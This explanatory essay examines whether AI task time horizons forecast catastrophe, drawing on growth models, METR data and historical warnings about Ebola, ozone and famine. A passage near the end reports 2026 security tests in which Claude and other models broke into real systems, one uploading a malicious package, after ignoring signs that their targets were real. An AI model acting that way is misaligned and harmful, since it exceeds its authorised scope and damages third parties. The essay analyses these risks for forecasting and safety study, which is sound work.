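Kremer also tested the idea on regions that rising seas cut off from each other at the end of the last ice age. If larger populations invent more, then regions with more land, and therefore more people at the start, should have ended up with better technology and more people per square kilometre. By 1500 the regions ranked as expected, with Europe, Asia and Africa together first, then the Americas, Australia, Tasmania, and finally tiny Flinders Island, where the people had died out. The match is striking, but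 five regions are very few, and Eurasia also had more animals and plants that people could domesticate, which could also explain its lead.

The demographic transition broke the loop because rising output no longer led to faster population growth. Kremer allowed for this by assuming that population growth rises with income in poor societies and falls with it in rich ones, so population does not reach infinity in his full model.

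### Whether AI could restore the old feedback

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted a similar curve to world economic output since 10,000 BC. In the central estimate, output reaches infinity in 2047. Roodman did not believe this would happen, but took the result as a sign that growth might accelerate a great deal.

Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, explains how this could happen even though the original loop has stopped. If AI systems can replace people in both production and research, more output pays for more AI systems, which produce more ideas, which raise output again. An economy can build computers much faster than families raise children, and rising incomes do not reduce computer production the way they reduce birth rates. Davidson concluded that growth in world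 output of more than 30% a year, about ten times the current rate, was plausible before 2100 but far from certain.

Economic growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, and a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. If that pattern continued, the next tenfold increase would take a few decades. But income per head in the leading economies has grown steadily at about 2% a year for about 150 years. In a survey that Open Philanthropy cites, every expert thought it 90% likely that average annual growth per head up to 2100 would stay below 5%. They had been shown only 20th-century figures, and the survey did not mention AI.

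The hyperbola in Roodman's model fits the recent past badly. Its date of 2047 for infinite output requires the economy already to be growing twice as fast as it is. In the model, the growth rate doubles each time output rises about 3.5-fold, so the number of years left until output becomes infinite is roughly 1.8 divided by the growth rate. The model's central figure for growth in 2020 was 7%, which leaves 26 years. Actual world growth had averaged about 3.5%, which would leave 52 years, and the 2% typical of rich countries would leave 90.

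Estimates of output in the distant past help little in choosing a curve, since nobody measured world output in 5000 BC. Researchers have inferred it from guesses about population and living standards, and a smooth curve through a few guesses isn't evidence that growth was smooth. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Robin Hanson (2000) fitted the same kind of data with separate exponentials. In his account, the economy doubled roughly every 900 years under farming, and industry eventually cut that to about 15 years. If Hanson is right, the Industrial Revolution was a regime change rather than a point on a single accelerating curve. Another such jump is possible, but the curve can't be used to predict when it would happen.

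Using Roodman's curve to predict when powerful AI will arrive has a more basic problem. The curve describes a loop in which output creates new inventors, who raise output further. That loop has been broken in rich countries for over a century, and AI would already have to be very capable to restore it. The curve gives information about how fast growth might be after AI restores the loop, but almost none about when that will happen.

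A sceptic who extends 2% growth to 2100 has a similar problem. Open Philanthropy's report argues that in most economic models, growth stays exponential only if some constant has exactly the right value, and otherwise speeds up or slows down. The best explanation of the steady 2% is that the number of researchers has grown exponentially while ideas have become harder to find. World population will probably level off this century, so growth should eventually slow too, unless AI takes over the research. Steady exponential growth is therefore a good forecast for the next ten years, but the least likely of the three outcomes over a long period.

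### The faster trend in AI time horizons

The suspected regime change in the time horizons of AI systems is an acceleration. METR compared doubling times from the task set it used in 2025 with those from the larger set it adopted in January 2026. Ranges are 95% intervals and are included where METR gives them.

| Models released | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days |
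| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

On the new tasks, the doubling time since 2023 is about four months, compared with six and a half months for the whole period. Press reports took a shorter doubling time of 3.6 months (110 days) from Kinniment and colleagues. This does not indicate a further acceleration, because it is longer than the 89 days that METR found for models since 2024.

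To test for a break in a trend, a statistician can fit a line that is allowed to bend at some date τ:

log₂ h = a + b · t + c · max(0, t − τ)

Here h is the horizon and t the release date in years. The horizon doubles b times a year before the break date τ and b + c times a year afterwards, so a test for a break checks whether c is further from zero than chance would explain. The usual test assumes that the statistician chose τ in advance. Someone who tries every possible date and keeps the best one will often find a break in pure noise. In the standard case, the test statistic then has to exceed about 8.7, rather than the usual 3.8, for the result to be significant at the 5% level.

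When METR's researchers introduced the time-horizon measure in March 2025, they suggested that growth might have sped up in 2024, but only six models supported this. Suppose that six models appear at even intervals over one year, that their horizons typically miss the trend by half a doubling, and that the best estimate of the doubling time is four months. The 95% interval then runs from 2.6 to nine months, which still includes the old doubling time of seven months. If the same six models are spread over three years, the interval narrows to 3.4 to 4.9 months. Confirming a new growth rate mostly requires data over a longer period, and adding more models from the same few months helps much less.

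Estimates from single years varied a lot. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025, compared with about 210 days historically. By these estimates, the trend had barely changed in 2024, the year METR's researchers had suspected a break.

The choice of tasks also affects the slope. On the old tasks, GPT-4 (March 2023) had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and Opus 4.5 (November 2025) had one of 289 minutes, so the horizon doubled every 172 days. On the new tasks, the same two models had horizons of 3.5 and 320 minutes, which shortens the doubling time by about an eighth, to 151 days. METR suspects that the added tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

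The break could be an illusion, because Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. The best models passed through this range in 2023 and 2024, about when the trend seemed to speed up, so their horizons could have jumped without much improvement in ability. METR (2026) judged in a March research note that the horizons would probably stay within their existing intervals if a task's difficulty could differ from the time it takes humans, but those intervals are wide.

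Doubling times below and above the easy range give a rough check on the speed-up. The horizon doubled every 7.3 months between GPT-2 (two seconds, February 2019) and GPT-4 (3.5 minutes, March 2023), and every 3.7 months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes, February 2025) and Opus 4.5 (320 minutes, November 2025). The speed-up therefore appears even without the easy range, although each rate depends on only two models.

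Errors in the human times are an unlikely explanation too. METR treats the time a task takes people as known exactly, even when few people tried it, some failed, or nobody succeeded and the time had to be estimated. In ErnestScribbler's check, allowing for this uncertainty widened the intervals for the horizons by 14%, and counting the failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling times barely changed. If all human times are too short by the same factor, correcting them raises every horizon by that factor, which moves the line on a logarithmic chart up without making it steeper.

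An error that grows with task length would change the slope, and the bias that ErnestScribbler could not test is one such error. Stronger professionals would finish the hardest tasks sooner than typical professionals, so long tasks would look shorter than they are and the horizons of recent models would be too low. Correcting for this would make the estimated growth in recent years faster, so the bias does not support doubts about the acceleration.

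METR's researchers had very little evidence for an acceleration in March 2025, but they turned out to be right. The most convincing evidence came later. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in November 2025, and Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. If the press report of a horizon of one 40-hour working week in November 2026 is right, the horizon doubled three times in twelve months, or once every four months.

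### What caused the change, and whether it will last

METR explains in its guide to the measure that an exponential fitted the horizons up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola did. The comparison did not include an exponential whose growth rate changes partway through. After a single change, growth continues at the new rate, while on a hyperbola the growth rate keeps rising. Which of these is more likely depends on what caused the growth rate to change.

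The leading explanation for the break is the large-scale use of reinforcement learning to train reasoning models. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* supports this by measuring how well models do when they have to answer without first writing out their reasoning. The time horizons it estimates doubled about half as fast as METR's, and the two trends separated after GPT-4. The comparison isn't exact, because Redwood used questions rather than long software tasks, but it suggests that written reasoning accounts for most of the gains since GPT-4.

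The timing fits less neatly with the idea that reinforcement learning caused the acceleration. Greenblatt had thought that a large expansion of reinforcement learning might produce a horizon of eight hours by August 2025, but the best model then had a horizon of just over two hours, and Greenblatt saw no very large jumps. If reinforcement learning was the cause, it acted through steady gains over two years.

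AI's help with research came too late to explain a break in 2024. It is a more plausible explanation for the more recent speed-up that METR found at Anthropic, but Davidson attributes some of that speed-up to reinforcement learning making improvements easier to find, without any increase in research effort.

The two causes lead to opposite forecasts. If AI is speeding up its own development, doubling times should keep getting shorter, but if the cause is reinforcement learning, they should get longer once the computing used for it can no longer grow faster than developers' total computing. A simple version of the second argument assumes that the horizon grows in proportion to the computing used for the main training method. A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth a year, which is about how fast developers have been expanding reinforcement learning. Total training computing has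 grown about fourfold a year. If reinforcement learning slowed to that rate, the horizon would double every six months, which is close to its long-run trend before 2024, when computing was growing at a similar pace.

The match at both speeds is suggestive, but it may be a coincidence, since nobody has shown that horizons are proportional to computing. This version also leaves out better algorithms, which should add to growth.

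There is weak evidence that such a slowdown began in 2026. The horizon rose from 17 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in April to 40 hours by November, which is 1.2 doublings in a little over seven months, or one every six months. But METR's interval for Mythos Preview is very wide. If the true figure was at the bottom of it, the horizon has since doubled about every three months, and if it was at the top, the horizon hasn't grown.

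The answer changes the date by less than a year for dangers that require only a month of human work, but it matters much more for higher thresholds. Getting from a horizon of 40 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 5.6 doublings, which is 20 months at the current pace and just under three years if a doubling takes six months. If developers could no longer increase their spending and had to rely on better chips, computing power might grow by only about 50% a year, and the 5.6 doublings would take almost ten years.

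## Whether the measured quantity tracks the harm

An AI system's horizon is a proxy for its ability to cause a catastrophe, which nobody can measure directly. The harm premise assumes that the two rise together. If they don't, a forecaster could predict to the month when AI systems will reach a horizon of one working year and still be wrong about what happens then. The trend could continue as predicted without any disaster, or a disaster could come while the horizon is still at a level that seems safe.

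Suppose that the quantity that matters, z, depends on the proxy x in this way:

z = c · x^k

Suppose the harmful quantity z equals c times the proxy raised to the power k. When k is 1, z and the proxy grow at the same rate, and a c below 1 only delays the danger by a fixed time. When k is one half, z takes twice as long as the proxy to grow by any given factor. The relationship can also change over time, especially once people start optimizing for the proxy.

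### The metal reserves of 1972

*The Limits to Growth* listed the known reserves of 19 minerals and fuels and calculated how long each would last if use kept growing exponentially. The table covers three of the metals. The calculated run-out dates use 1972 as the starting year, the amounts mined are approximate, and today's reserves come from the US Geological Survey's *Mineral Commodity Summaries* (2025).

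| Metal | Reserves in the 1972 book | Calculated end | Miners had extracted that much by | Mined 1972–2024 | Reserves today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 11,000 tonnes | 1981 | about 1981 | 120,000 tonnes | 64,000 tonnes |
| Tin | 4.4 million tonnes | 1987 | about 1992 | 13 million tonnes | just over 4 million tonnes |
| Copper | 280 million tonnes | 1993 | about 2001 | 700 million tonnes | 980 million tonnes |

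Miners extracted as much gold as the 1972 reserves table in *The Limits to Growth* listed almost exactly on schedule, and as much tin and copper as it listed within eight years of the calculated dates. Copper use grew by about 2.4% a year rather than the 4.6% the book assumed, but that made little difference over two decades. The metals didn't run out, even though the forecast of use was roughly right.

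The Geological Survey counts as reserves only ore that companies have located and could extract profitably at the time of the estimate. Drilling costs money, and a company gains little by looking for ore that it won't mine for fifty years. Copper reserves in 1972 would have lasted 36 years at that year's rate of use, and today's reserves would last about 43 years at today's rate. For gold the figures are 11 and 19 years, and for tin 17 and 14. These numbers mostly reflect how far ahead mining companies plan.

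Reserves also grow when poorer ore becomes worth mining. From the 1970s, miners increasingly extracted gold by trickling cyanide solution through heaps of crushed low-grade rock, which earlier miners would have left in the ground. The price of gold had also risen steeply after governments stopped fixing it.

The Club of Rome team expected reserves to grow, so it also calculated dates for five times the known amounts. What miners have extracted since 1972 plus what remains today comes to about four times the original figure for tin, six times for copper and 17 times for gold, so five was a reasonable guess for tin and copper. With five times the reserves, copper was due to run out in 2020, but by then miners had extracted less than half of that larger amount. Slower growth in use mattered over such a long period, so this date failed because the continuation premise was wrong, whereas the 1993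 date failed mainly because the reserve figure measured the wrong thing.

Reserve figures leave out how much rock, energy and water each tonne of metal requires, and these rise as ores get poorer, so a growing reserve doesn't prove that all is well, either. World3 used a better proxy than the book's table, because industry in the model declines when obtaining resources takes up too much equipment, however much is left in the ground.

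A proxy can hide a disaster, as catch rates did in the Newfoundland cod fishery. In the 1980s trawlers there kept catching plenty of cod per hour because the remaining fish gathered in dense shoals and the boats had become better at finding them. Government scientists relied partly on those catch rates and badly overestimated the stock. In 1992 Canada had to close the fishery, and some 30,000 people lost their jobs.

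### What a time horizon leaves out

In January 2026, one of the original time-horizon paper's main authors listed the measure's limitations in a METR note. The largest is that horizons differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work. They were similar in mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that required looking at a screen and operating a computer, partly because models had poor vision. The author estimated Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

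Most of METR's tasks also require no knowledge of a particular workplace, and such knowledge saves people a lot of time. Lewis points out that METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as outside professionals at jobs taken from maintaining METR's code. A job that takes an outsider five hours may take the person who usually does it half an hour, so an AI with a five-hour horizon might replace only half an hour of that person's work.

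The tasks are also self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. In METR's test suite, the AI never exchanges messages with a person during a task. The note leaves open whether a model with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job alone or only with the usual feedback from a manager.

The essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”* (2025) argues more generally that length is a poor measure of difficulty. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail through the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. Within METR's suite, however, Nguyen and Fithian found that the time a task takes people is a good guide to how hard it is for AI, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty barely changes with length. Length works less well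 elsewhere. When OpenAI tested models on paid freelance programming jobs, success had no correlation with the price of the job, which should reflect the hours involved. METR's note does not explain this result.

The same essay argues that benchmarks favour the skills AI already has. A program can grade a task only if somebody knows exactly what a solution looks like, and many important problems are hard because nobody knows that. Developers can also train on anything a program can grade. METR's note concedes this and adds that a benchmark free of the problem would need more realistic training environments than AI companies can build. Developers are therefore optimising for something very close to the proxy, even if nobody trains on METR's own tasks.

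Some evidence suggests that this has skewed the measurements. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but found no acceleration on a fourth, which used unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI warns that the fourth measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

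METR tested the gap more directly in its November 2026 update by adding tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America, relaying a report in *MIT Technology Review*, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been sceptical of claims about AI, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

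How bad the first result is depends on how often people's designs would satisfy the same judges. But it concerns a skill that AI must have for the argument from AI research to hold. An AI that can't tell a useful experiment from a useless one can still write the code for both. The difference is hard to teach through reinforcement learning, because it's hard to define what makes a research direction successful and slow to confirm that one was.

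Defenders of the measure reply that it can forecast well without capturing everything. In the comments on *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, one commenter compares it to the regular improvement of language models with size, which nobody can derive from first principles either. METR's original paper also found a similar trend on its messier and tidier tasks, although models did worse on the messier ones. In the formula, c would then be well below 1 and k close to 1, which implies a delay but no change of pace. Another commenter objects that even METR's messy tasks were not very messy. The objection is fair, because a steady trend across automatically graded tasks is weak evidence about tasks that no program can grade.

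### "5,000 times more capable"

By late 2025 the best time horizon had passed 2.8 hours, 5,000 times GPT-2's two seconds. That doesn't mean AI had become 5,000 times more capable, though some arguments about coming catastrophe rely on numbers like this.

Lewis argues against treating capability as proportional to the time horizon. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, three months later, had one of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that 426-minute increase would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone who has used both models would believe.

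The time people need for a task rises very steeply with its difficulty. Lewis could do a mathematics doctoral student's exam question only after weeks with the textbooks, while the student might take an hour. The enormous ratio between those times isn't a sensible measure of how much better the student is at mathematics. On METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to solving about six percentage points more of them, so a 5,000-fold increase, or 12.3 doublings, corresponds to about 74 percentage points. Somebody who solves 70% of the tasks has ten times the horizon of somebody who solves 50%, but few employers would consider the first person ten times as good.

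"Seventy-four points" sounds much tamer than "5,000 times", but both describe the same results, and a sceptic who prefers the smaller number is being no more accurate than someone who prefers the larger one. A catastrophe argument should list things that AI can do now but could not do before, and give some reason to think that one of them is dangerous.

A time horizon also doesn't translate directly into useful work. METR explains in its note that some jobs are worth handing over only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, because errors are costly or hard to spot. Doubling the horizon doesn't double how much work AI takes over, because even if people step in half as often, each failure is likely to be more complicated and take longer to fix.

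### Internal data from OpenAI and Google

In November 2026, OpenAI and Google published figures on how AI performs in their own research. Naam compared these with the horizons expected from benchmarks. Because METR has not measured every model, Naam estimated each model's horizon from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times the horizon OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times the one Google found.

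Naam also compared both companies' figures with the best models anywhere. For 1 September the same method gave those models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon was therefore about 12 minutes and Google's about nine. The ratios of 33 and 41 are lower because they compare each company's figure with its own model. They test the proxy more fairly, since the larger ratios partly reflect one company's lead over another.

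The OpenAI data come from the company's post *Research acceleration* (2026), on how coding agents are changing its research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model. A single horizon averages over differences this large.

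The gap also depends heavily on the required success rate. If agents complete 46% of the tasks that take two to four hours, OpenAI's internal 50% horizon must be roughly two or three hours. The best 50% horizon on METR's tasks is about 40 hours, according to press reports. The gap at 50% success is therefore 13-fold to 20-fold, even against the best model from any company. At 80% success, the equivalent gap is 133-fold.

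A later addendum to Naam's post discusses three objections, one of which is that the Epoch index might be a poor basis for the comparison. The conversion is uncertain for horizons longer than METR can measure well, but this can't account for the whole gap. By May, METR had directly measured an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, about 15 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. This could explain some of the 133-fold gap, but not the 33-fold gap, which comes from comparing OpenAI's model only with its own benchmark scores. The objection matters more for the conclusion that powerful AI is far away, because the most advanced company would reach the danger first. Naam complains that Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's and that it made METR remove the most compelling evidence from its assessment. That is a good reason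 to demand the data, but it does not answer the objection.

The third objection, which could matter a great deal, is that some real tasks are impossible, for instance because the idea behind an experiment is wrong. If 15% of tasks are impossible, a model has to succeed at 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% of all tasks. On METR's fitted curve, going from 80% to 94% shortens the horizon by about the same factor as going from 50% to 80%, typically around five. A model with an 80% horizon of one hour on possible tasks would therefore appear to have an 80% horizon of 12 minutes on all tasks. Its 50% horizon would shrink by only about a third. If 20% of tasks were impossible, no model could have an 80% horizon, however capable it became.

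METR warns in its note of the same problem in benchmarks, where a few broken tasks can make every model's 99% horizon zero. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of their tasks was impossible, so the internal 80% figures are too unreliable for a precise ratio. The gap at 50% is much more reliable, and is still about four doublings.

Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon was growing much more slowly than the forecasts implied, which could delay the danger more than the gap does. Suppose a benchmark horizon of 40 hours doubles every 3.6 months, and the danger begins at a real-world horizon of one working month. If the real-world horizon is 33 times shorter than the benchmark horizon but grows equally fast, it reaches that point in a little over two years. If it grows half as fast, it takes more than four years.

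But the growth figures cover only the four months from June to October, and a fixed share of impossible tasks would hold back growth at 80% as models improved. Researchers may also have given the agents harder and vaguer work as they came to trust them, which would hide some of the improvement. Giving each model the same set of real tasks would settle this. METR has begun something similar with its experiment on a fixed research task, but so far it has only one task, and a program can grade it.

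### From capability to catastrophe

Even a perfect measure of capability would cover only part of the harm premise. The ability to do a month of skilled work is not in itself catastrophic, whether a system or a person has it. The table lists the argument's other assumptions and the kinds of evidence that would bear on them more directly than a time horizon does.

| What has to be true | More direct evidence |
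|---|---|
| The AI can do the harmful work itself | Tests on that kind of work, such as breaking into realistic networks |
| It does harm unprompted, or somebody directs it to | Behaviour in tests and in ordinary use, and records of misuse |
| It can get at the systems, money or materials it needs | Checks on permissions and network connections, and past breaches |
| The damage spreads beyond what people can absorb | Past cyberattacks, outages and epidemics |

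The relevant success rate depends on the kind of harm. An attacker who can try again after each failure needs very little reliability. With a 1% chance per attempt, 300 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. A secret 20-step plan that any mistake would expose needs much higher reliability. It succeeds about 1% of the time at 80% reliability per step, and about 82% of the time at 99%. The usual 50% horizon therefore understates the danger from repeated attempts and overstates the danger from secret plans.

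The bias towards work that a program can grade also matters more for some dangers than others. An attempt to break into a computer either works or doesn't, usually within seconds, so time horizons may be a fairly good proxy for hacking skill. They are a much worse proxy for the ability to seize political power, where feedback is slow and nobody can practise. Making a biological weapon falls somewhere in between, because it takes laboratory work that METR's tasks don't include.

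A malicious person can also supply the judgement that the AI lacks. The horizon measures what a model can do alone, so it may understate what a person and a model can do together. An agent that completes 46% of multi-hour tasks unaided would be poor at running a criminal scheme by itself, but it could be a very useful assistant to a criminal.

The length of a task is also a poor guide to how much damage it can do. In January 2003 a 376-byte computer worm called Slammer infected about 75,000 machines, most of them within ten minutes, and disrupted cash machines and an emergency call centre in the United States. The horizon gives no reason to think that danger begins at one month of work. Kwa and colleagues chose that level partly because new employees need about that long to settle into a job and start being useful, which has little to do with how much harm an AI could cause.

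Several incidents in 2026 provide more direct evidence. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had disregarded signs that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide their actions. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered other companies' systems during tests. METR investigated how agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

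The testers in the Anthropic cases had asked the models to hack something, so the break-ins are little evidence that AI will attack people unprompted. But they are strong evidence that a model may not stop when its instructions no longer fit its surroundings, and they show that a model can gain access through an ordinary mistake by the people running a test. We can't calculate a rate from four cases in an unknown number of tests, and none of the four came close to a catastrophe. Still, they provide evidence about the second and third rows of the table, and another doubling of the time horizon would provide almost none.

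## Warnings that bring about their own correction

After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its research and rebuilt its security. If companies and governments keep responding like this, AI may never cause a catastrophe, and the people who warned of one will seem wrong. Social scientists call a forecast self-defeating when people's response to it stops it from coming true. The no-correction premise is that the response will be too weak or too late.

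### Conditional forecasts and predictions

A conditional forecast describes what will happen if nothing changes. A prediction describes what will actually happen, including whatever people do in response. Suppose an epidemiologist gives a city a 90% chance of a severe epidemic if it does nothing and a 5% chance if it closes its schools, and thinks it 70% likely that the schools will close. The epidemiologist's prediction is then

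0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 90% = 30.5%

Even if all these numbers are right, the epidemic probably won't happen, and many people will remember the 90%.

Suppose a forecaster puts a city's risk of an epidemic at 90% if it does nothing and 5% if it closes its schools. A sceptic agrees on the 5% but puts the risk without action at only 10%. If the schools close and no epidemic follows, the outcome doesn't show who was right, because both gave it a 95% chance. If the city does nothing and still escapes, the evidence favours the sceptic by nine to one. Warnings that nobody acted on are therefore the best test of the people who issue them.

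Defenders of a bad forecast can always excuse it by saying that the warning worked. They should be able to show that the response to the warning began before the trend turned and was large enough to turn it.

### Ebola in 2014

In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) projected that Liberia and Sierra Leone would report 550,000 Ebola cases by 20 January 2015 if nothing changed. It estimated that only two in five cases were being reported, which put the projected true total at about 1.4 million. When the epidemic ended in 2016, the reported total, which also included Guinea, was about 28,600.

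The 1.4 million includes unreported cases, but the 28,600 that people often compare it with does not. The fairer comparison is with the projection of 550,000, which also leaves out unreported cases. The two countries had reported about 19,000 cases by 20 January, so that projection was still 29 times too high.

The CDC's model, fitted to Ebola cases in Liberia up to 28 August, projected about 23,000 reported cases by the end of October, but the country reported 6,525. Washington and Meltzer (2015), in *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, estimated how much of that gap the response explained. They estimated that specialised treatment units alone prevented 2,244 cases, or 14% of the gap. Including community care centres and other settings where patients infected fewer people raised the figure to 9,097, or 55%. The estimate starts on 23 September, so it leaves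 out the effect of anything people did earlier. It also comes from the same model as the projection, so it can't show whether the projection was sound.

The CDC's projection came too late to explain why cases in Liberia began to fall. According to *Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic* (2014), new cases there peaked in the week of 14–20 September, just before the CDC published it. Earlier warnings may have helped. The World Health Organization had declared an international emergency on 8 August, and *Harnessing Case Isolation and Ring Vaccination to Control Ebola* dates the start of a larger effort in Liberia to 5 September. In Sierra Leone that effort began around 8 October and cases peaked in mid-November, so the CDC's warning could have made a difference there.

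Researchers still disagree about how much the extra hospital beds mattered. The United Nations wanted two treatment beds for every patient, but *The Ebola outbreak, 2013–2016* reports that it reached this target only in January 2015, when cases were already falling in most areas. In *Evidence for Declining Numbers of Ebola Cases*, Nyenswah, Westercamp and colleagues (2014) examined treatment-unit admissions and laboratory tests from the county around Monrovia, which had about half of Liberia's cases, and found a decline there too, so the fall was not just a failure to count the sick. Liberians probably did much to bring cases down by burying their dead more safely and avoiding contact with the sick.

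Modest changes of this kind can stop an epidemic. *Understanding Ebola* cites a UN estimate that each patient infected about 1.4 others in September and fewer than one by December. When each patient infects 1.4 others, preventing just under 30% of infections is enough to make case numbers fall. A projection made a few weeks earlier can then be wrong by a factor of 29, even if it described the disease correctly at the time.

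### The ozone layer

The evidence that a warning caused its own correction is much stronger in the case of the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which at first required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs. Later amendments ended nearly all production in those countries by 1996.

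Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world without the Montreal Protocol, in which production of ozone-destroying chemicals kept growing by 3% a year. In the simulation, ozone fell 17% below its 1980 level by 2020 and 67% below it by 2065. In the real world, ozone outside the polar regions is about 2% below its level before 1980.

The comparison for 2020 is more convincing than the one for 2065. By 2065, growth of 3% a year would have raised production to ten times its 1987 level. Even if governments had failed to agree in 1987, they would probably have acted later as skin cancers increased and crops suffered. The simulation therefore shows what the treaty prevented only if nobody would have corrected the problem later.

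Nobody can observe the world without the Montreal Protocol, but scientists have confirmed the chemistry behind the warning in laboratories and in the atmosphere. In Live Science's *Climate Success Story*, Newman reported that ozone-depleting chemicals were declining as expected and that ozone should return to its 1980 level by 2032. The World Meteorological Organization's 2022 assessment put that date at about 2040 for most of the world and 2066 for the Antarctic, so recovery is under way but slower than Newman expected.

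Experts on the danger didn't necessarily expect the politics to go this well. Richard Stolarski, who worked on the simulation, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had expected less from the treaty.

### The famines that Ehrlich predicted

Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* cannot be defended as a warning that people heeded, because it predicted disaster whatever people did. The Genetic Literacy Project (2026) quotes its prediction that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". ACSH's *'Population Bomb' Turns 50* quotes a version that adds the 1980s. Ehrlich also wrote that nothing could prevent a large rise in the world's death rate.

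Famines in Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ethiopia and elsewhere killed several million people in the 1970s and 1980s, only a few per cent of the number Ehrlich predicted. The world's death rate fell from 13 per thousand people around 1970 to 10 in the late 1980s, according to the online encyclopedia entry *The Population Bomb*. Famines killed about 1.1 million people in the 2010s, when the population was twice as large as in 1968.

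According to the same entry, Ehrlich estimated in 2009 that hunger had killed 200 to 300 million people since 1968. A total that large has to include people who died of diseases made worse by malnutrition. Such deaths were common long before 1968, and the estimate covers forty years, so it doesn't support a forecast of sudden mass famine. When Ehrlich died in March 2026, the New York Times obituary called the forecasts premature. That is too generous, because the population growth they were based on has since slowed to less than 1% a year.

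New crop varieties did much to prevent the famines. The American plant breeder Norman Borlaug began working on wheat in Mexico in 1944 and eventually produced short, sturdy plants that could carry heavy heads of grain without falling over. With fertiliser and irrigation, they yielded far more than older varieties. India imported 18,000 tonnes of the seed in 1966. In spring 1968 it harvested 16.5 million tonnes of wheat, a third more than its previous record, and by 1971 the harvest was close to 24 million tonnes.

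The correction was already under way when Ehrlich's book came out in May 1968. Older warnings contributed to it. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for Borlaug's research, and its officials worried about population and food for much the same reasons as Ehrlich. Borlaug shared the worry, and in his 1970 Nobel lecture he described the new crops as a breathing space of about three decades.

Ehrlich later conceded that he had underestimated the new crops, according to a biography on PaperBackSwap, but he also credited the fall in birth rates that the book had called for. Lower birth rates matter a great deal over fifty years, but they came too late to be what prevented famine in the 1970s. World population grew by about 1.9% a year in that decade, compared with 2.0% in the 1960s. If it had kept growing at 2.0%, there would have been only about 1% more people to feed in 1980.

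The fear of overpopulation also did harm. In 1976 the Indian government sterilised more than six million men, many of them under threat of losing pay, housing or food rations. People judging a warning should consider what it leads governments to do as well as the disaster it might prevent.

### Response lag and doubling time

In all three cases, people could see the danger while it was still fairly small, through sick patients, atmospheric measurements or earlier famines. Somebody was able and willing to act, and a remedy was available or close. Doctors knew how to isolate patients, chemical companies were developing substitutes for CFCs, and breeders had better wheat.

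The remaining condition is speed. If a response takes L months and the quantity doubles every D months, the quantity grows by a factor of

2^(L/D)

before the response takes effect. The table gives rough figures for each case, and for an AI law that takes 18 months to start.

| Case | Doubling time | Response | Growth meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola in Liberia | 15–20 days | 40 days, from the emergency declaration to the peak | 4 to 6 times |
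| CFCs | 23 years at 3% a year | 13 years, from the first warning to the treaty | 1.5 times |
| Population and food | 35 years at 2% a year | 24 years, from Borlaug's first work to the 1968 harvest | 1.6 times |
| AI time horizons | 3.6 months | 18 months | 32 times |

The result depends on when the count starts. Doctors in West Africa had asked for more help well before August, and *Projected Treatment Capacity Needs in Sierra Leone* notes that many people criticised the international response as slow. But the differences between the rows are too large for the starting date to matter much. Governments took 13 years to agree on CFCs, which was soon enough because production would not have doubled in that time. At AI's current pace, there would be 43 doublings in 13 years.

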